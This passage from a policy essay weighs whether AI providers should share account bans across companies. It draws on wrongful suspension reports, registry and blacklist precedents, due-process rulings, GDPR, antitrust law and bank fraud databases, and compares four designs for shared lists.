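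OpenAI's figures are less helpful. Its *Trust & transparency* gives totals for government requests and child safety reports, but none for bans or appeals. The company also publishes data files on its moderation in the European Union. According to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, these files count some warnings as suspensions, so adding up the suspensions would overstate the number of people who lost access.

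*Public Data*, a page by the campaign against account restrictions No AI Lockout, lists no figures from OpenAI or Google comparable to Anthropic's. It does mention a November 2025 announcement by Google's advertising business that it had cut incorrect suspensions by more than 80%. Google must have had some way of counting them, so AI companies could presumably count theirs.

### What outside reviewers find

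Social media companies have more experience with appeals. The European Commission says platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users have appealed to them since the EU's Digital Services Act took effect. Those decisions include deleted posts as well as closed accounts.

The act also lets users take a dispute to an independent body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, handles complaints about platforms including Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it disagreed with the platform in 59% of cases where it could examine the content in the year to March 2026. For account suspensions, the figure was 35%. These aren't error rates either, because users choose which disputes to bring.

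The 35% comes from fewer than 150 cases, although the centre received more than 5,000 eligible complaints about suspensions. In the vast majority of those complaints, the platform didn't supply the post that had led to the suspension, and sometimes it said it couldn't find the post. If AI companies keep such poor records, a company that receives another's ban will have no way to check it.

### Wrongful suspensions at OpenAI and Google

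In June 2026, OpenAI said on its status page that an "issue" had caused it to suspend some accounts incorrectly, and that it was restoring them. It didn't say how many accounts it had wrongly suspended.

One person who lost an account that month had OpenAI's approval to use its models for security work, under a program called Trusted Access for Cyber. According to the user's forum thread, *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives*, OpenAI eventually apologized and restored the account, but not the paid subscription. Others in the thread reported that OpenAI had rejected their appeals almost instantly, in one case within ten minutes.

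In *Account Deactivated*, a user called rvarella complained that OpenAI was denying appeals despite a known bug. An employee confirmed that some accounts had been "incorrectly deactivated" and told affected users to contact support. If OpenAI did reject appeals from users locked out by the bug, those bans would appear as confirmed in a table like Anthropic's. The table might also omit accounts that a company restores in bulk, because they weren't restored through appeals.

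These forum posts are the users' own accounts, and some of the writers may have broken the rules. But several describe the kind of mistake that one would expect from software looking for hackers:

- A recruiter for cybersecurity jobs pasted candidates' résumés into ChatGPT and lost the account for "Cyber Abuse", according to *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*. The candidates were applying for jobs that involve attacking systems to test them. OpenAI rejected the appeal.
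- A doctoral student who researches the security of language models lost an account for the same reason. In *Help! Banned (API + everything) > OpenAI Recognized Their Error*, the student quotes an email in which OpenAI admitted that it had "incorrectly issued a warning". The account stayed locked. The email mentions only the warning, so OpenAI may not have decided that the ban was a mistake, but the student understandably thought so.

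Google has had similar trouble with Antigravity, its coding tool. In *Suspended from Antigravity & Gemini Code Assist*, a user called vrbarros asked about a suspension, and a Google employee replied that the company was rolling out a "system-wide automated unban". When the user mentioned a browser extension that showed how much of their usage allowance was left, the employee defended the suspension, saying that Google's terms forbid third-party tools that connect to the service.

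That suspension was correct under Google's rules. On a shared list of dangerous users, it would be a false positive, because the violation concerned metered usage and put nobody in danger. A company can apply its own rule correctly and still mislead other companies if it shares the ban without the reason.

If OpenAI's bans had spread automatically in June, a fault in one company's software would have cut people off from every participating provider. Restoring their ChatGPT accounts would not have restored their accounts with other providers unless the correction had spread too.

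### What errors cost on other lists

The evidence on how much being listed can hurt people comes from lists with much heavier consequences than losing access to a chatbot. The most worrying evidence is about children. The Adam Walsh Act requires states to register juveniles aged 14 and over for certain violent sex offenses, according to the SMART Office's *Registration and Notification of Juveniles Who Commit Sexual Offenses*.

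Letourneau and colleagues surveyed 251 boys aged 12 to 17 in treatment for problem sexual behavior, and compared those who were registered with unregistered boys of similar age, race and severity of offense. The registered boys were four times as likely to report a suicide attempt in the past 30 days, and twice as likely to report that someone had sexually assaulted them in the past year. They were also five times as likely to say an adult had approached them for sex. A survey at a single point in time can't prove that registration caused these differences, and Letourneau has campaigned against registering children. But the results would be alarming even if registration explained only part of them.

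Most of these children pose little danger. *Sex offender registration and notification act with adolescents* cites a pooled analysis of 33,783 young people, of whom about 5% were known to have committed another sex offense within roughly five years. Letourneau puts the rate below 3% in the most recent decade of studies. Courts found that the children on the registry had committed the offense, so they are not false positives, but at the lower rate a state has to list more than 30 of them to include one who will be caught committing another.

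Adults on registries report losing jobs and homes. In a 2005 survey of 121 registrants in Kentucky by the criminologist Richard Tewksbury, about 43% said they had lost a job because of the registry, and 45% said they had lost or been refused a place to live. Flattery and Nöel criticized this kind of research for relying on registrants' own explanations. Still, it is plausible that an employer or landlord who looks up an applicant on a public website will choose someone else.

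Police gang databases are closer to AI bans in one respect, because officers can add people who have no conviction. California's state auditor examined the shared database CalGang in 2016, when it held more than 150,000 names. Police agencies couldn't properly justify including 13 of the 100 people whose entries the auditor checked. The database also contained 42 people whose recorded birth dates made them less than a year old when police added them. For 28 of these, the stated reason was that they had admitted to being gang members. Most of the dates were presumably typing errors, which a simple check would have caught. Some agencies also used the database to screen job applicants, although its purpose was to help investigators.

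The closest precedent for companies sharing a list among themselves is the Consulting Association, a British organization that kept secret files on 3,213 construction workers. More than 40 building firms paid it to check the names of job applicants. Many of the files recorded union activity or complaints about safety. Workers whom the firms turned away didn't know why, so they couldn't challenge the information in their files. The data protection regulator raided the association's office in 2009 and closed it down. In 2016 several large firms apologized in court and paid compensation.

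The blacklist shows how much damage private companies can do when they control most of the jobs in an industry and check the same hidden list, although it did not begin as a safety measure. A secret list of banned AI users would be less harmful as long as people can earn a living without AI.

### What losing every AI service would cost

A ban by one company takes away past work as well as future access. The doctoral student banned by OpenAI lost more than two years of conversations, including research, along with prepaid credits. Another researcher, in *Account Suspension Appeal*, lost access to the outlines and data analysis for a paper and said this had slowed the writing considerably. A provider could avoid much of this harm by letting banned users download their files, unless the files are dangerous.

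A person banned by one provider can sign up with a competitor the same day, but losing access to all the major providers would be costly for a programmer who works mainly with AI tools. If those tools save five hours a week and an hour is worth $50, the programmer loses $12,500 over a year of 50 working weeks. An employee who can't use the company's AI account might also have to explain why, and an employer may find it easier to hire someone else than to work out whether a provider made a mistake.

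A wrongly banned student would lose less money but could not wait as long. A ban that takes two months to correct can last most of a semester. If classmates use AI to find sources and check their code, the banned student has to do the same assignments without it.

Open-weight models reduce the loss for people who know how to run or rent one, since the best are only months behind the leading closed models. That helps a programmer more than a recruiter or a nurse. Renting one also depends on whether the companies that host these models apply the shared list. A more complete cross-provider ban works better against misusers, but it also does more harm to everyone listed by mistake.

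### How sure should a company be?

Making bans harder to impose would protect innocent users but would also leave more misusers with their accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that include scams, surveillance and attempts at biological misuse. Their victims can't appeal, and many never learn that an AI model played a part. Van Rootselaar killed eight people after OpenAI had judged that her first account didn't justify calling the police.

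In the first table, adding a second reviewer spares about 47 innocent people from a ban and lets about four more misusers keep their accounts. This is worthwhile unless letting a misuser keep an account does more than about 11 times as much harm as a wrongful ban.

More generally, a ban does more good than harm if

p × B > (1 − p) × C, which means p > C ÷ (B + C)

- p is the probability that the person is a misuser.
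- B is the harm that the ban prevents if they are.
- C is the harm that the ban does if they aren't.

Suppose that a ban by one company would prevent $5,000 of fraud, because the fraudster would commit the rest elsewhere, and that the same ban would cost an innocent programmer $500. The company should ban the user if it is more than 9% sure that the user is a fraudster. If sharing the ban would prevent another $5,000 of fraud but raise the cost to an innocent programmer to $12,500, the extra cost is $12,000, so the company should share the ban only if it is more than 71% sure.

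When one reviewer has confirmed misuse, the probability that the person is a misuser is 63%, which falls between these thresholds. In this example, the company should close the account but not share the ban. If a second, independent reviewer agrees, the probability rises to 97% and sharing is justified. A company therefore needs stronger evidence to share a ban than to impose it, unless sharing prevents far more harm than the original ban did.

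Biological weapons may be such a case. If sharing a ban would prevent an expected $1 million of harm, the threshold falls to about 1.2%, which would allow more than 80 innocent people on the list for every misuser. Many people would reject that even if the arithmetic is right, because the innocent people alone would suffer for everyone else's protection. A confidential warning for other companies to investigate would harm innocent people much less than a ban, so it needs far less certainty.

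A company left to set its own threshold for bans may choose the wrong one, because it bears only part of the harm from a wrongful ban or a missed attacker. A wrongful ban usually loses it one subscription, while a missed attacker can bring dozens of lawsuits, so it has good reason to ban too readily. Its incentives are different for big customers. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has warned investors that stricter enforcement could slow its revenue growth. Individual users are therefore probably the most exposed to wrongful bans, because a company loses little revenue by banning one of them.

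## Due process and the law on shared lists

American states can put people on a public sex offender registry without a hearing on whether they are dangerous, because a criminal court has already convicted them. When officials list people on suspicion alone, courts have often required due process, meaning fair procedure such as notice, reasons and a chance to reply.

An AI ban rests on a finding that no court has tested, but the Constitution's guarantee of due process binds governments, not companies. A banned user therefore has to rely mostly on ordinary laws about credit reporting, data protection, online platforms and competition, which cover only some kinds of shared list.

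### Why registrants get no hearing

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Connecticut Department of Public Safety v. Doe* (2003). A registrant argued that Connecticut had implied he was dangerous by putting him on its website, and he wanted a hearing to prove otherwise. Two lower courts agreed with him and blocked the public registry.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Connecticut listed everyone convicted of certain crimes and said on its website that officials had not assessed anyone's risk. The court called a hearing on whether Doe was dangerous "a bootless exercise", because he would have stayed on the list even if he had proved he was harmless. Only his conviction mattered, and he had already had a chance to contest that at trial. Justice Scalia argued that Doe had no more right to such a hearing than a 15-year-old has to a hearing to prove that he drives safely.

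Doe had challenged only the procedure, so the court didn't decide whether it was fair to publish every offender's details. Justice Souter added that Connecticut let judges exempt some offenders but not others, and that registrants could still challenge where the state drew that line.

An AI company could adopt Connecticut's approach by listing everyone who did a certain thing, such as using a model to write ransomware, regardless of the risk they pose now. The company would not need to predict anyone's behavior, but someone would still have to establish that the user did it. In Connecticut, a criminal court had already established what the person did.

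### When a list becomes a punishment

On the same day, the Supreme Court decided *Smith v. Doe*, a case about Alaska's registry. The Constitution forbids states from increasing the punishment for a crime after someone has committed it, and Alaska had registered people for crimes that predated its law. The court held, by six votes to three, that registration was a civil measure and not a punishment. One reason was that Alaska's registrants could live and work where they liked.

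By 2011, Michigan barred most people on its sex offender registry from living, working or "loitering" within 1,000 feet of a school. It also required them to report in person soon after changes as minor as a new email account. In *Does v. Snyder* (2016), a federal appeals court ruled that these rules amounted to punishment, so Michigan couldn't apply them to people whose crimes predated them. The judges also saw little evidence that the restrictions prevented reoffending.

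The rule against retroactive punishment doesn't apply to companies, but AI bans could easily create the problem it addresses. Someone who lost one account in 2025 may not have appealed because they could simply switch to a competitor's service. If providers added their old bans to a new shared list, that person would lose every account over a finding they had little reason to contest at the time.

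North Carolina went further than Michigan in one respect by making it a felony for registrants to use social networks that children could join. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the state had prosecuted more than 1,000 people under this law, including Lester Packingham, who had posted on Facebook about a good experience in traffic court.

The court struck the law down because it restricted far too much lawful speech. Registrants, including those who were trying to reform, lost access to a main source of news, job advertisements and public debate. The justices assumed that a state could pass narrower laws, such as a ban on contacting children.

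A law that barred people with a record of misuse from every chatbot would face the same objection, since people also use chatbots to follow the news and apply for jobs. A ban on using AI to break into computers would be much easier to defend. *Packingham* didn't affect the social networks' own rules, so Facebook remained free to bar convicted sex offenders, as it does.

### Lists built on suspicion

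*Humphries v. County of Los Angeles* (Bybee, 2009) concerns a listing that depended on an investigator's opinion. In 2001 Craig Humphries' 15-year-old daughter accused him and his wife Wendy of months of abuse. Police arrested the couple, and officials placed their two other children in foster care.

A doctor who had removed a skin cancer from the girl had examined her whole body several times during those months and seen no sign of abuse. One court later declared the parents "factually innocent", and another found the allegations "not true". But the day after the arrests, a detective had recorded the case as "substantiated", which put both parents on California's Child Abuse Central Index.

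Investigators had to submit every report of abuse to the index unless they judged it to be false, inherently improbable, an accident or not abuse, so even reports that nobody could confirm were listed. These "inconclusive" entries expired after ten years if no new report arrived, but "substantiated" entries never did. State law had no procedure for challenging either kind. The Humphries could only ask the detective to change his mind, but he had left the department.

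To win, the couple had to pass what lawyers call the stigma-plus test. Harm to someone's reputation (the stigma) doesn't entitle them to a hearing unless the government also changes their legal rights or status (the plus). Two Supreme Court cases from the 1970s show the difference:

- In *Wisconsin v. Constantineau*, a police chief put a woman on a list of excessive drinkers, which made it illegal to sell her alcohol. She was entitled to notice and a hearing.
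- In *Paul v. Davis*, police gave shops a flyer with the names and photographs of suspected shoplifters. A man on the flyer got a warning from his boss, who had happened to see it. He had no right to a hearing, because the law didn't require anyone to do anything with the flyer.

Of the examples in these cases, the police chief's list is closest to a cross-provider ban, because the chief used it to tell every seller to refuse one customer. The flyer is more like signal sharing.

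The Humphries' case fell in between, because some California agencies had to check the index before licensing people to look after children but then had to investigate and reach their own conclusion. The court held that the delay and extra scrutiny were enough of a burden. It held the same for agencies that checked the index only out of habit, because an optional check can work like a required one. By that logic, a signal that companies always treat as a ban counts as one, even if they call it something else.

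The court then weighed what the couple stood to lose, the risk of mistakes that a better procedure would prevent, and the burden that procedure would place on the state. Mistakes seemed likely, because a pilot study in San Diego County had found that about half of one agency's entries should come off the index because the supporting records no longer existed. If that was typical, some 400,000 of the state's 800,000 entries had the same problem. The judges added that false entries make a list less useful, since an index of the whole population would identify nobody. They ruled that California had to give people a fair chance to challenge their listing. The state later limited the index to substantiated reports and introduced hearings.

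The same weighing applies to AI bans. Suppose providers share 1,000 bans after a single review, 370 of them are wrong (as in the earlier example of a rare kind of misuse), and each wrongful ban costs the banned person $12,500. A second review at $100 a case would cost $100,000. If it caught even a tenth of the mistakes, it would prevent about $460,000 of harm.

Governments have more freedom with records they keep to themselves. Callahan (2020) contrasts the index, which many outside bodies could consult, with an internal database used mainly by county child welfare agencies. James Endy objected to abuse allegations that remained in the internal database even though they were marked "unfounded". The Ninth Circuit, which had ruled for the Humphries, held that these entries did not meet the stigma-plus test. An AI provider's private notes on a suspicious user are like that internal database,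 but they become more like the index once other companies can act on them.

### The No Fly List

The No Fly List bars people from flights to, from and within the United States. Officials can add someone on "reasonable suspicion" of a link to terrorism, which takes far less evidence than a conviction.

In 2005 police handcuffed and detained Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, when she tried to board a flight in San Francisco. It took her until 2014 to prove in court that an FBI agent had ticked the wrong boxes on a form. By then the mistake had spread to other government databases, and the judge ordered officials to trace and correct it in all of them.

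Ibrahim needed a lawsuit because the government would not tell people whether they were on the list or why. In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), a federal court in Oregon ruled that this secrecy violated due process. The government then began telling American citizens and permanent residents who had been refused boarding whether they were on the list. It also gave many of them an unclassified summary of the reasons and let them reply in writing.

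An appeals court accepted the new procedure in 2019, although officials still withheld some evidence and held no live hearing. National security therefore justified withholding some information from people, but not all of it. An AI company would struggle to argue that its reasons for banning a suspected fraudster need more secrecy than a terrorism investigation.

### When the Constitution would reach an AI ban

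None of these rulings helps someone whom every AI company refuses to serve on its own initiative. Courts treat a private company as part of the government only in a few situations, mainly when the government compels its decision, when the two act jointly, or when the company does a job that traditionally belongs to the state alone, and running a chatbot is not such a job.

A tip from an official usually doesn't make a company's ban a government action subject to constitutional due process. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim against Twitter by a user whose post a California state office had reported, because Twitter had applied its own rules. If the police gave an AI company a user's name and the company investigated and closed the account, a court would probably treat the closure as the company's own decision.

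Courts can intervene when officials use threats to press companies into acting against others. In 1963 the Supreme Court stopped a Rhode Island commission from sending booksellers' suppliers lists of objectionable books along with reminders that it could recommend prosecution. In 2024 the Court let the National Rifle Association sue a New York regulator for allegedly pressing insurers to drop it because of its views. But both cases were against officials and concerned speech, so they don't establish that a banned customer could force a company to reopen an account.

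Government pressure is also hard to prove. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the plaintiffs said that federal officials had pushed social networks to delete their posts. They lost because they couldn't link particular deletions to the officials. The government has leverage over AI companies; it imposed export controls on two Anthropic models for 18 days in 2026, according to Just Security. But a banned user would still have to show that officials had used such leverage to get that user banned.

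If a law required providers to check a list and refuse everyone on it, people on the list would become entitled to a hearing. Wisconsin's liquor shops were private businesses too, but the law required them to refuse anyone listed, so the woman on the list had a right to one. A mandatory list would also solve the weakest-link problem, since no provider could opt out, but its supporters would have to accept hearings as part of it.

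A private organization can count as part of the government if Congress gives it a special role. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that NCMEC, the nonprofit that receives reports of child abuse material, was subject to the constitutional limits on searches, largely because of its duties and powers under federal law. A national clearinghouse for banned AI users might be treated the same way.

### Credit reporting law

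The American law that comes closest to regulating a private list of banned users is the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. It applies to organizations, including nonprofits, that regularly collect information on people's character, reputation or way of life and supply it to others for decisions about loans, insurance, jobs or certain other transactions that the person has started.

A clearinghouse that told AI companies which applicants other companies had banned for fraud would arguably fit this description, but no court is known to have decided the point. If the act applied, it would impose several duties:

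- The clearinghouse would need reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy".
- When someone disputed an entry, the clearinghouse would normally have 30 days to investigate, and would have to delete anything it couldn't verify.
- A company that turned someone away because of an entry would have to tell them so and name the clearinghouse.
- Most negative information would have to drop out of reports after seven years. Criminal convictions are an exception.

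The federal government has enforced these duties. HireRight, the company that handles Uber and Lyft's list of dangerous drivers, paid $2.6 million in 2012 to settle federal charges that included failing to take reasonable steps to keep its background reports accurate.

But the act doesn't count a company's report of its own dealings with a customer as a consumer report, so it probably doesn't apply when one provider tells another directly that it has banned someone for fraud. It might apply if both used a central database. Companies could therefore avoid the act's duties by sharing information less formally, which would make mistakes harder to find.

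In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court distinguished between errors a company shares and errors that stay in its files. A car dealer had refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because a report from TransUnion, a credit bureau, marked him as a possible match for someone on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion had compared only first and last names, and it had put similar alerts in the files of 8,184 other people in the lawsuit. The Court held that only the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses could seek damages for the inaccurate alerts, because the others had suffered no concrete harm from them.

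### European data protection

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies however companies organize a list. Under Article 10, they may process data about criminal convictions and offenses only under official control or where a law with suitable safeguards allows it, so a private company can't decide on its own to keep a register of criminals.

Whether Article 10 of the GDPR covers mere suspicions depends partly on national law. Britain, which kept the GDPR's rules after leaving the EU, expressly includes alleged offenses. A shared list of people who tried to commit fraud would therefore probably need a specific legal basis in many countries. The "industry peers" clause in OpenAI's privacy policy informs users that sharing may happen, but a company's policy can't provide the legal permission that Article 10 requires. A list of people who connected an unapproved browser extension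 would more likely fall outside Article 10, since that isn't a crime.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by software that have legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions, such as decisions necessary for a contract, but the person can then usually demand human review and contest the result.

Companies can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by splitting a decision between them. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score calculated for a bank by Schufa, a German credit agency, was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it. Similarly, if one AI company's software labels a user a criminal and a second company closes the user's account because of that label, the first company may be responsible for the decision.

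Having an employee click "approve" is not enough either. In the same year, an Amsterdam appeals court ruled for several drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic.

It is less clear whether an AI ban is significant enough for Article 22. Someone who can switch to another chatbot in five minutes has a weak case, while a programmer shut out by every major provider has a much better one. Sharing a ban could therefore bring it under Article 22 even if the original decision was not covered.

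Article 19 of the GDPR requires a company that corrects or deletes someone's data to inform everyone it gave the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If OpenAI had shared the bans that its software fault caused in June 2026, it would have had to pass on the corrections for users the GDPR protects.

### Europe's rules for online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates account suspensions more directly, and its duties depend on the type of service:

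- A hosting service, which stores information for its users, must explain why it suspended an account. The explanation has to cover the facts, the rule that the user broke and any use of automated tools.
- An online platform, which also spreads users' content to the public, must accept free complaints for at least six months, and software alone may not decide them. Users can then turn to an independent body such as Appeals Centre Europe.

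Platforms must also suspend people who frequently post clearly illegal content, but only after a warning and "for a reasonable period of time". They have to consider how often the person posted such content, how serious it was and what the person intended. This makes temporary exclusion the norm for repeat offenders, but a platform can still close accounts permanently under its own terms.

The act was written for services that host or spread what people post, so it fits AI models awkwardly. A public feed of AI-generated videos is fairly clearly an online platform. A private conversation with a chatbot doesn't reach the public, so the rules on complaints and temporary suspensions probably don't cover it. The duty to give reasons might apply if storing the conversation makes the chatbot a hosting service. OpenAI publishes transparency reports under the act, but that doesn't establish which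 duties apply to which of its products. The smallest companies are exempt from the platform duties.

### Antitrust law and joint refusals

Antitrust law matters to everyone on a shared list because it limits what competitors may agree to do together. An AI company acting alone can normally refuse a customer for almost any reason. If several companies agree to refuse the same customer, their agreement is a joint refusal to deal, or group boycott, which can be illegal.

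Two Supreme Court cases suggest the legal limits on shared lists. In 1925 the court allowed cement makers to exchange information about builders who were cheating them, because each company still decided for itself how to respond. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their direct telephone lines to a Dallas securities dealer and refused to tell him why. The court held that this violated antitrust law, largely because the exchange had given him no notice, reasons or hearing.

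In 1985 the court narrowed *Silver*, which looks like the private equivalent of due process. It said that a lack of procedure doesn't by itself make a joint refusal to deal illegal, and that courts should usually examine the effect on competition. An AI blocklist limited to proven fraudsters would probably pass that test, since turning them away doesn't raise prices for anyone else.

The risk is greater when the people on the list compete with the companies that share it. The main example in *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) is Windsurf, a startup whose coding tool relied on Anthropic's models. In 2025, after reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf, Anthropic gave the startup less than five days' notice before cutting off most of its direct access. Anthropic made that decision alone, but if companies could put a rival on a shared list for "misuse", they could shut it out of most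 of the market. Ramzanali and Rajan cite an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received 88% of what businesses spent on access to models like these.

One proposal would forbid unreasonable discrimination between similar customers, with exceptions for unlawful activity and for misuse that creates fraud or security risks. Innkeepers in England have had a comparable duty since at least the fourteenth century. The proposed law is meant to protect companies that build products on AI models, and would also give them a way to demand a good reason for a ban.

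European competition law raises a similar concern about concentration. In 2006 the EU's highest court approved in principle a Spanish register that let lenders share information on borrowers, provided the market wasn't highly concentrated and all lenders had access on equal terms. The first condition would be hard to meet in the AI market.

### The companies' doubts and the proposed exemption

AI companies say they don't know what they may share. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were unsure how much information about model copying they could exchange under antitrust rules, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat*, which relied on Bloomberg's reporting. The International Center for Law & Economics quotes Anthropic as saying that clearer rules would help determine "whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards".

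The government caused some of this uncertainty. Just Security explains that in late 2024 the two federal antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors and hadn't replaced them. A company can ask the agencies about a specific plan, but an answer often takes months.

In 2014 the agencies announced that antitrust law shouldn't be a "roadblock" to sharing information about cyberattacks, and Congress passed an exemption the following year. An article in Lawfare suggests using that exemption as a model for AI safety. Guidance alone is weaker than an exemption because it doesn't bind private plaintiffs. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a private suit alleging that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development.

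The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July 2026, would create an exemption for AI but would do little for a shared ban list. It covers only grave risks, such as biological weapons, offensive hacking tools and the theft of models by hostile countries, and not ordinary fraud or stalking. Its protection for information sharing also explicitly doesn't permit "boycotting". Companies could tell each other about someone trying to build a biological weapon, but that protection wouldn't cover an agreement that none of them would serve that person.

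Another part of the bill protects agreements to delay or limit the release or "use" of AI, as long as the companies notify the Justice Department first. The boycott exception doesn't apply to this part, so companies might argue that this part covers a joint ban on someone trying to make a weapon. That would be a broad reading, since the provision seems to be about holding back dangerous models. The companies would also have to prove that they acted in good faith and almost entirely for security reasons.

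An exemption is uncertain. Senators secured a narrow one in the annual defense bill earlier in the year (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). But the companies also want permission to slow development together, which has made officials suspicious. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration called their request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. Andrew Ferguson, who heads one of the two antitrust agencies, also doubted the companies' sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

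Most of the antitrust experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption for joint slowdowns, though many wanted guidance. One warned of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". That history is a reason to keep any shared list narrow, but it has little bearing on whether one company may warn another about a fraudster. The cement case suggests that a company may give such a warning if the recipient decides for itself how to respond.

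### How British and Dutch banks share fraud warnings

British and Dutch banks have worked under rules like these for years. Cifas, a British nonprofit, runs a database in which banks and other companies record people they believe have committed or attempted fraud. A company must have clear enough evidence that the company could confidently report the person to the police. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles customers' disputes with banks, also expects more than suspicion.

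A Cifas entry normally lasts six years. Other members that find a match are supposed to investigate it rather than refuse the person automatically. Someone who disputes an entry complains first to the company that made it, and can then go to Cifas or, in many cases, the ombudsman.

Dutch financial institutions check a shared register in two steps. An employee screening an applicant sees only whether the person is listed. If so, the bank's security department asks the institution that made the entry what happened. To list someone for a suspected crime, an institution needs stronger evidence than the "reasonable suspicion" that makes someone a suspect in a police investigation. It must also decide that the benefit of the warning outweighs the harm to the person. Entries last at most eight years, and courts sometimes order a shorter period. The system satisfies Article 10 by operating with permission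 from the Dutch data protection authority.

| List | Evidence needed | How to challenge an entry | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut's sex offender registry in 2003 | A conviction | At the criminal trial and on appeal | After 10 years in most cases, never for sexually violent offenses |
| California's child abuse index before the *Humphries* ruling | A report that the investigator hadn't rejected as unfounded | By asking the investigator | After 10 years if inconclusive, never if "substantiated" |
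| No Fly List | Reasonable suspicion | In writing since 2015, then in court | No fixed date |
| Cifas | Enough to report the person to the police with confidence | Through the company, then Cifas or the ombudsman | Normally after 6 years |
| Dutch banks' register | More than reasonable suspicion, and a benefit that outweighs the harm | Through the institution, then a complaints body or court | After 8 years at most |

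Private companies can share findings without a conviction and still set a standard of evidence and an end date, as the banks' lists do. The results may still be unfair. Some people in Britain discover a Cifas entry only after another bank closes their account. Some of them are students who let a stranger move money through their account, and six years of limited access to banking is a heavy penalty for that.

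Banks also tend to have better evidence than AI companies. A fraudulent payment usually leaves a record and a victim, while an AI company may have only a conversation from which to infer the user's intent. Its evidence will often fall short of the banks' standard, at least for people who asked for something dangerous but are not known to have done anything with it.

### Notice, a chance to reply and an end date

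The Santa Clara Principles, which civil liberties groups and academics first published in 2018, are the best-known list of minimum safeguards for online bans. Under the principles, companies should tell users which rule they broke and how. Users should then be able to submit new information and appeal to a person who had no part in the original decision.

The principles concern a single company's decisions, so a shared list needs further safeguards. Banned users would have to know which other companies received the finding so that they could ask those companies to correct it. The company that made the finding would have to tell the others if an appeal succeeded. Each entry would need an end date, or at least a review date, since most people's risk falls over time.

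Security teams reply that notice can help dangerous users. A fraud ring that learns which messages gave it away can write the next ones differently. Someone planning an attack may destroy evidence or act sooner. Because of similar risks, the law in Britain and the United States generally forbids a bank to tell customers that it has reported them to the authorities for suspected money laundering.

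This is a strong argument for not telling the user during an investigation. If one company confidentially asks another to look at an account, telling the user would defeat the purpose. The argument is much weaker after a ban, because a user whose account has stopped working already knows that the company noticed something. Telling the user that other companies have received the finding reveals little more, except in the rare case where police are still watching.

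In sensitive cases, companies could delay notice to the user for a fixed period, such as 60 days, and require someone outside the investigation to approve any extension. They could also let an independent reviewer see the evidence they withhold from the user. Without such limits, a company could label any case sensitive and never explain its decision.

Companies can also explain a ban without revealing how they detected the misuse. The recruiter whom OpenAI banned for "Cyber Abuse" could have cleared up the mistake by explaining that the text came from job applicants' résumés, but only if OpenAI had said which conversation led to the ban. A real hacker would have learned much less from being told this, since the hacker wrote the messages and probably has a good idea which ones broke the rules.

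## Four designs compared

AI companies that want to stop banned users from moving to a competitor could choose among at least four designs:

- *Signals* (A): a provider confidentially warns the others about a user it has caught, and each of them investigates before doing anything.
- *Narrow bans* (B): when human reviewers confirm one of a few grave kinds of misuse, such as work on a biological weapon, every provider automatically excludes the person for a fixed time, say two years.
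- *Broad bans* (C): any provider's finding of misuse automatically excludes the person everywhere, for good.
- *Gated access* (D): providers share no list. Anyone can use an ordinary chatbot, but only verified users get the most dangerous capabilities.

Plans to reform sex offender registries include measures that closely resemble signals and narrow bans, and AI companies already use forms of gated access. Of the four designs, broad bans are the most like the registries that reformers want to replace.

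### The American Law Institute's police-only registry

In 2022, members of the American Law Institute approved a draft plan for confidential sex offender registries. Ellman (2021) describes the Institute as an independent body of leading lawyers and law professors. It drafts model laws, which states can adopt or ignore. According to the Institute's *Sexual Assault and Related Offenses*, people may cite the draft as the Institute's position until the official text comes out.

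Under the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (2022), police could consult the registry to investigate a specific crime. Victims could learn only that the offender lives, works or studies in their county. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly leaked an entry could go to prison for up to five years, whereas failing to register would be a misdemeanor.

Registration would last 15 years. It would end early for people who complete their supervision and treatment within the first ten years and commit no new sex offenses. Once registration ended, only police could see the entry.

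The draft also limits the restrictions officials can add to registration. Before restricting where someone lives or whether they can use the internet, an official would have to notify the person, consider their reply and explain in writing why a narrower measure wouldn't be enough. The person could challenge the decision in court, and the restriction could last no longer than the registration. If a court releases someone from the registry early and that person asks it to, the court would have to tell the other places where they are registered, and those in the same state would have to release them too.

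Three of the AI designs have counterparts in the draft. Its closed registry works like signals, and its procedure for extra restrictions would suit narrow bans. The draft also provides for background checks on people who want to work with children or other vulnerable people. Gated access is similar because it checks people only when they ask for something they could use to do serious harm.

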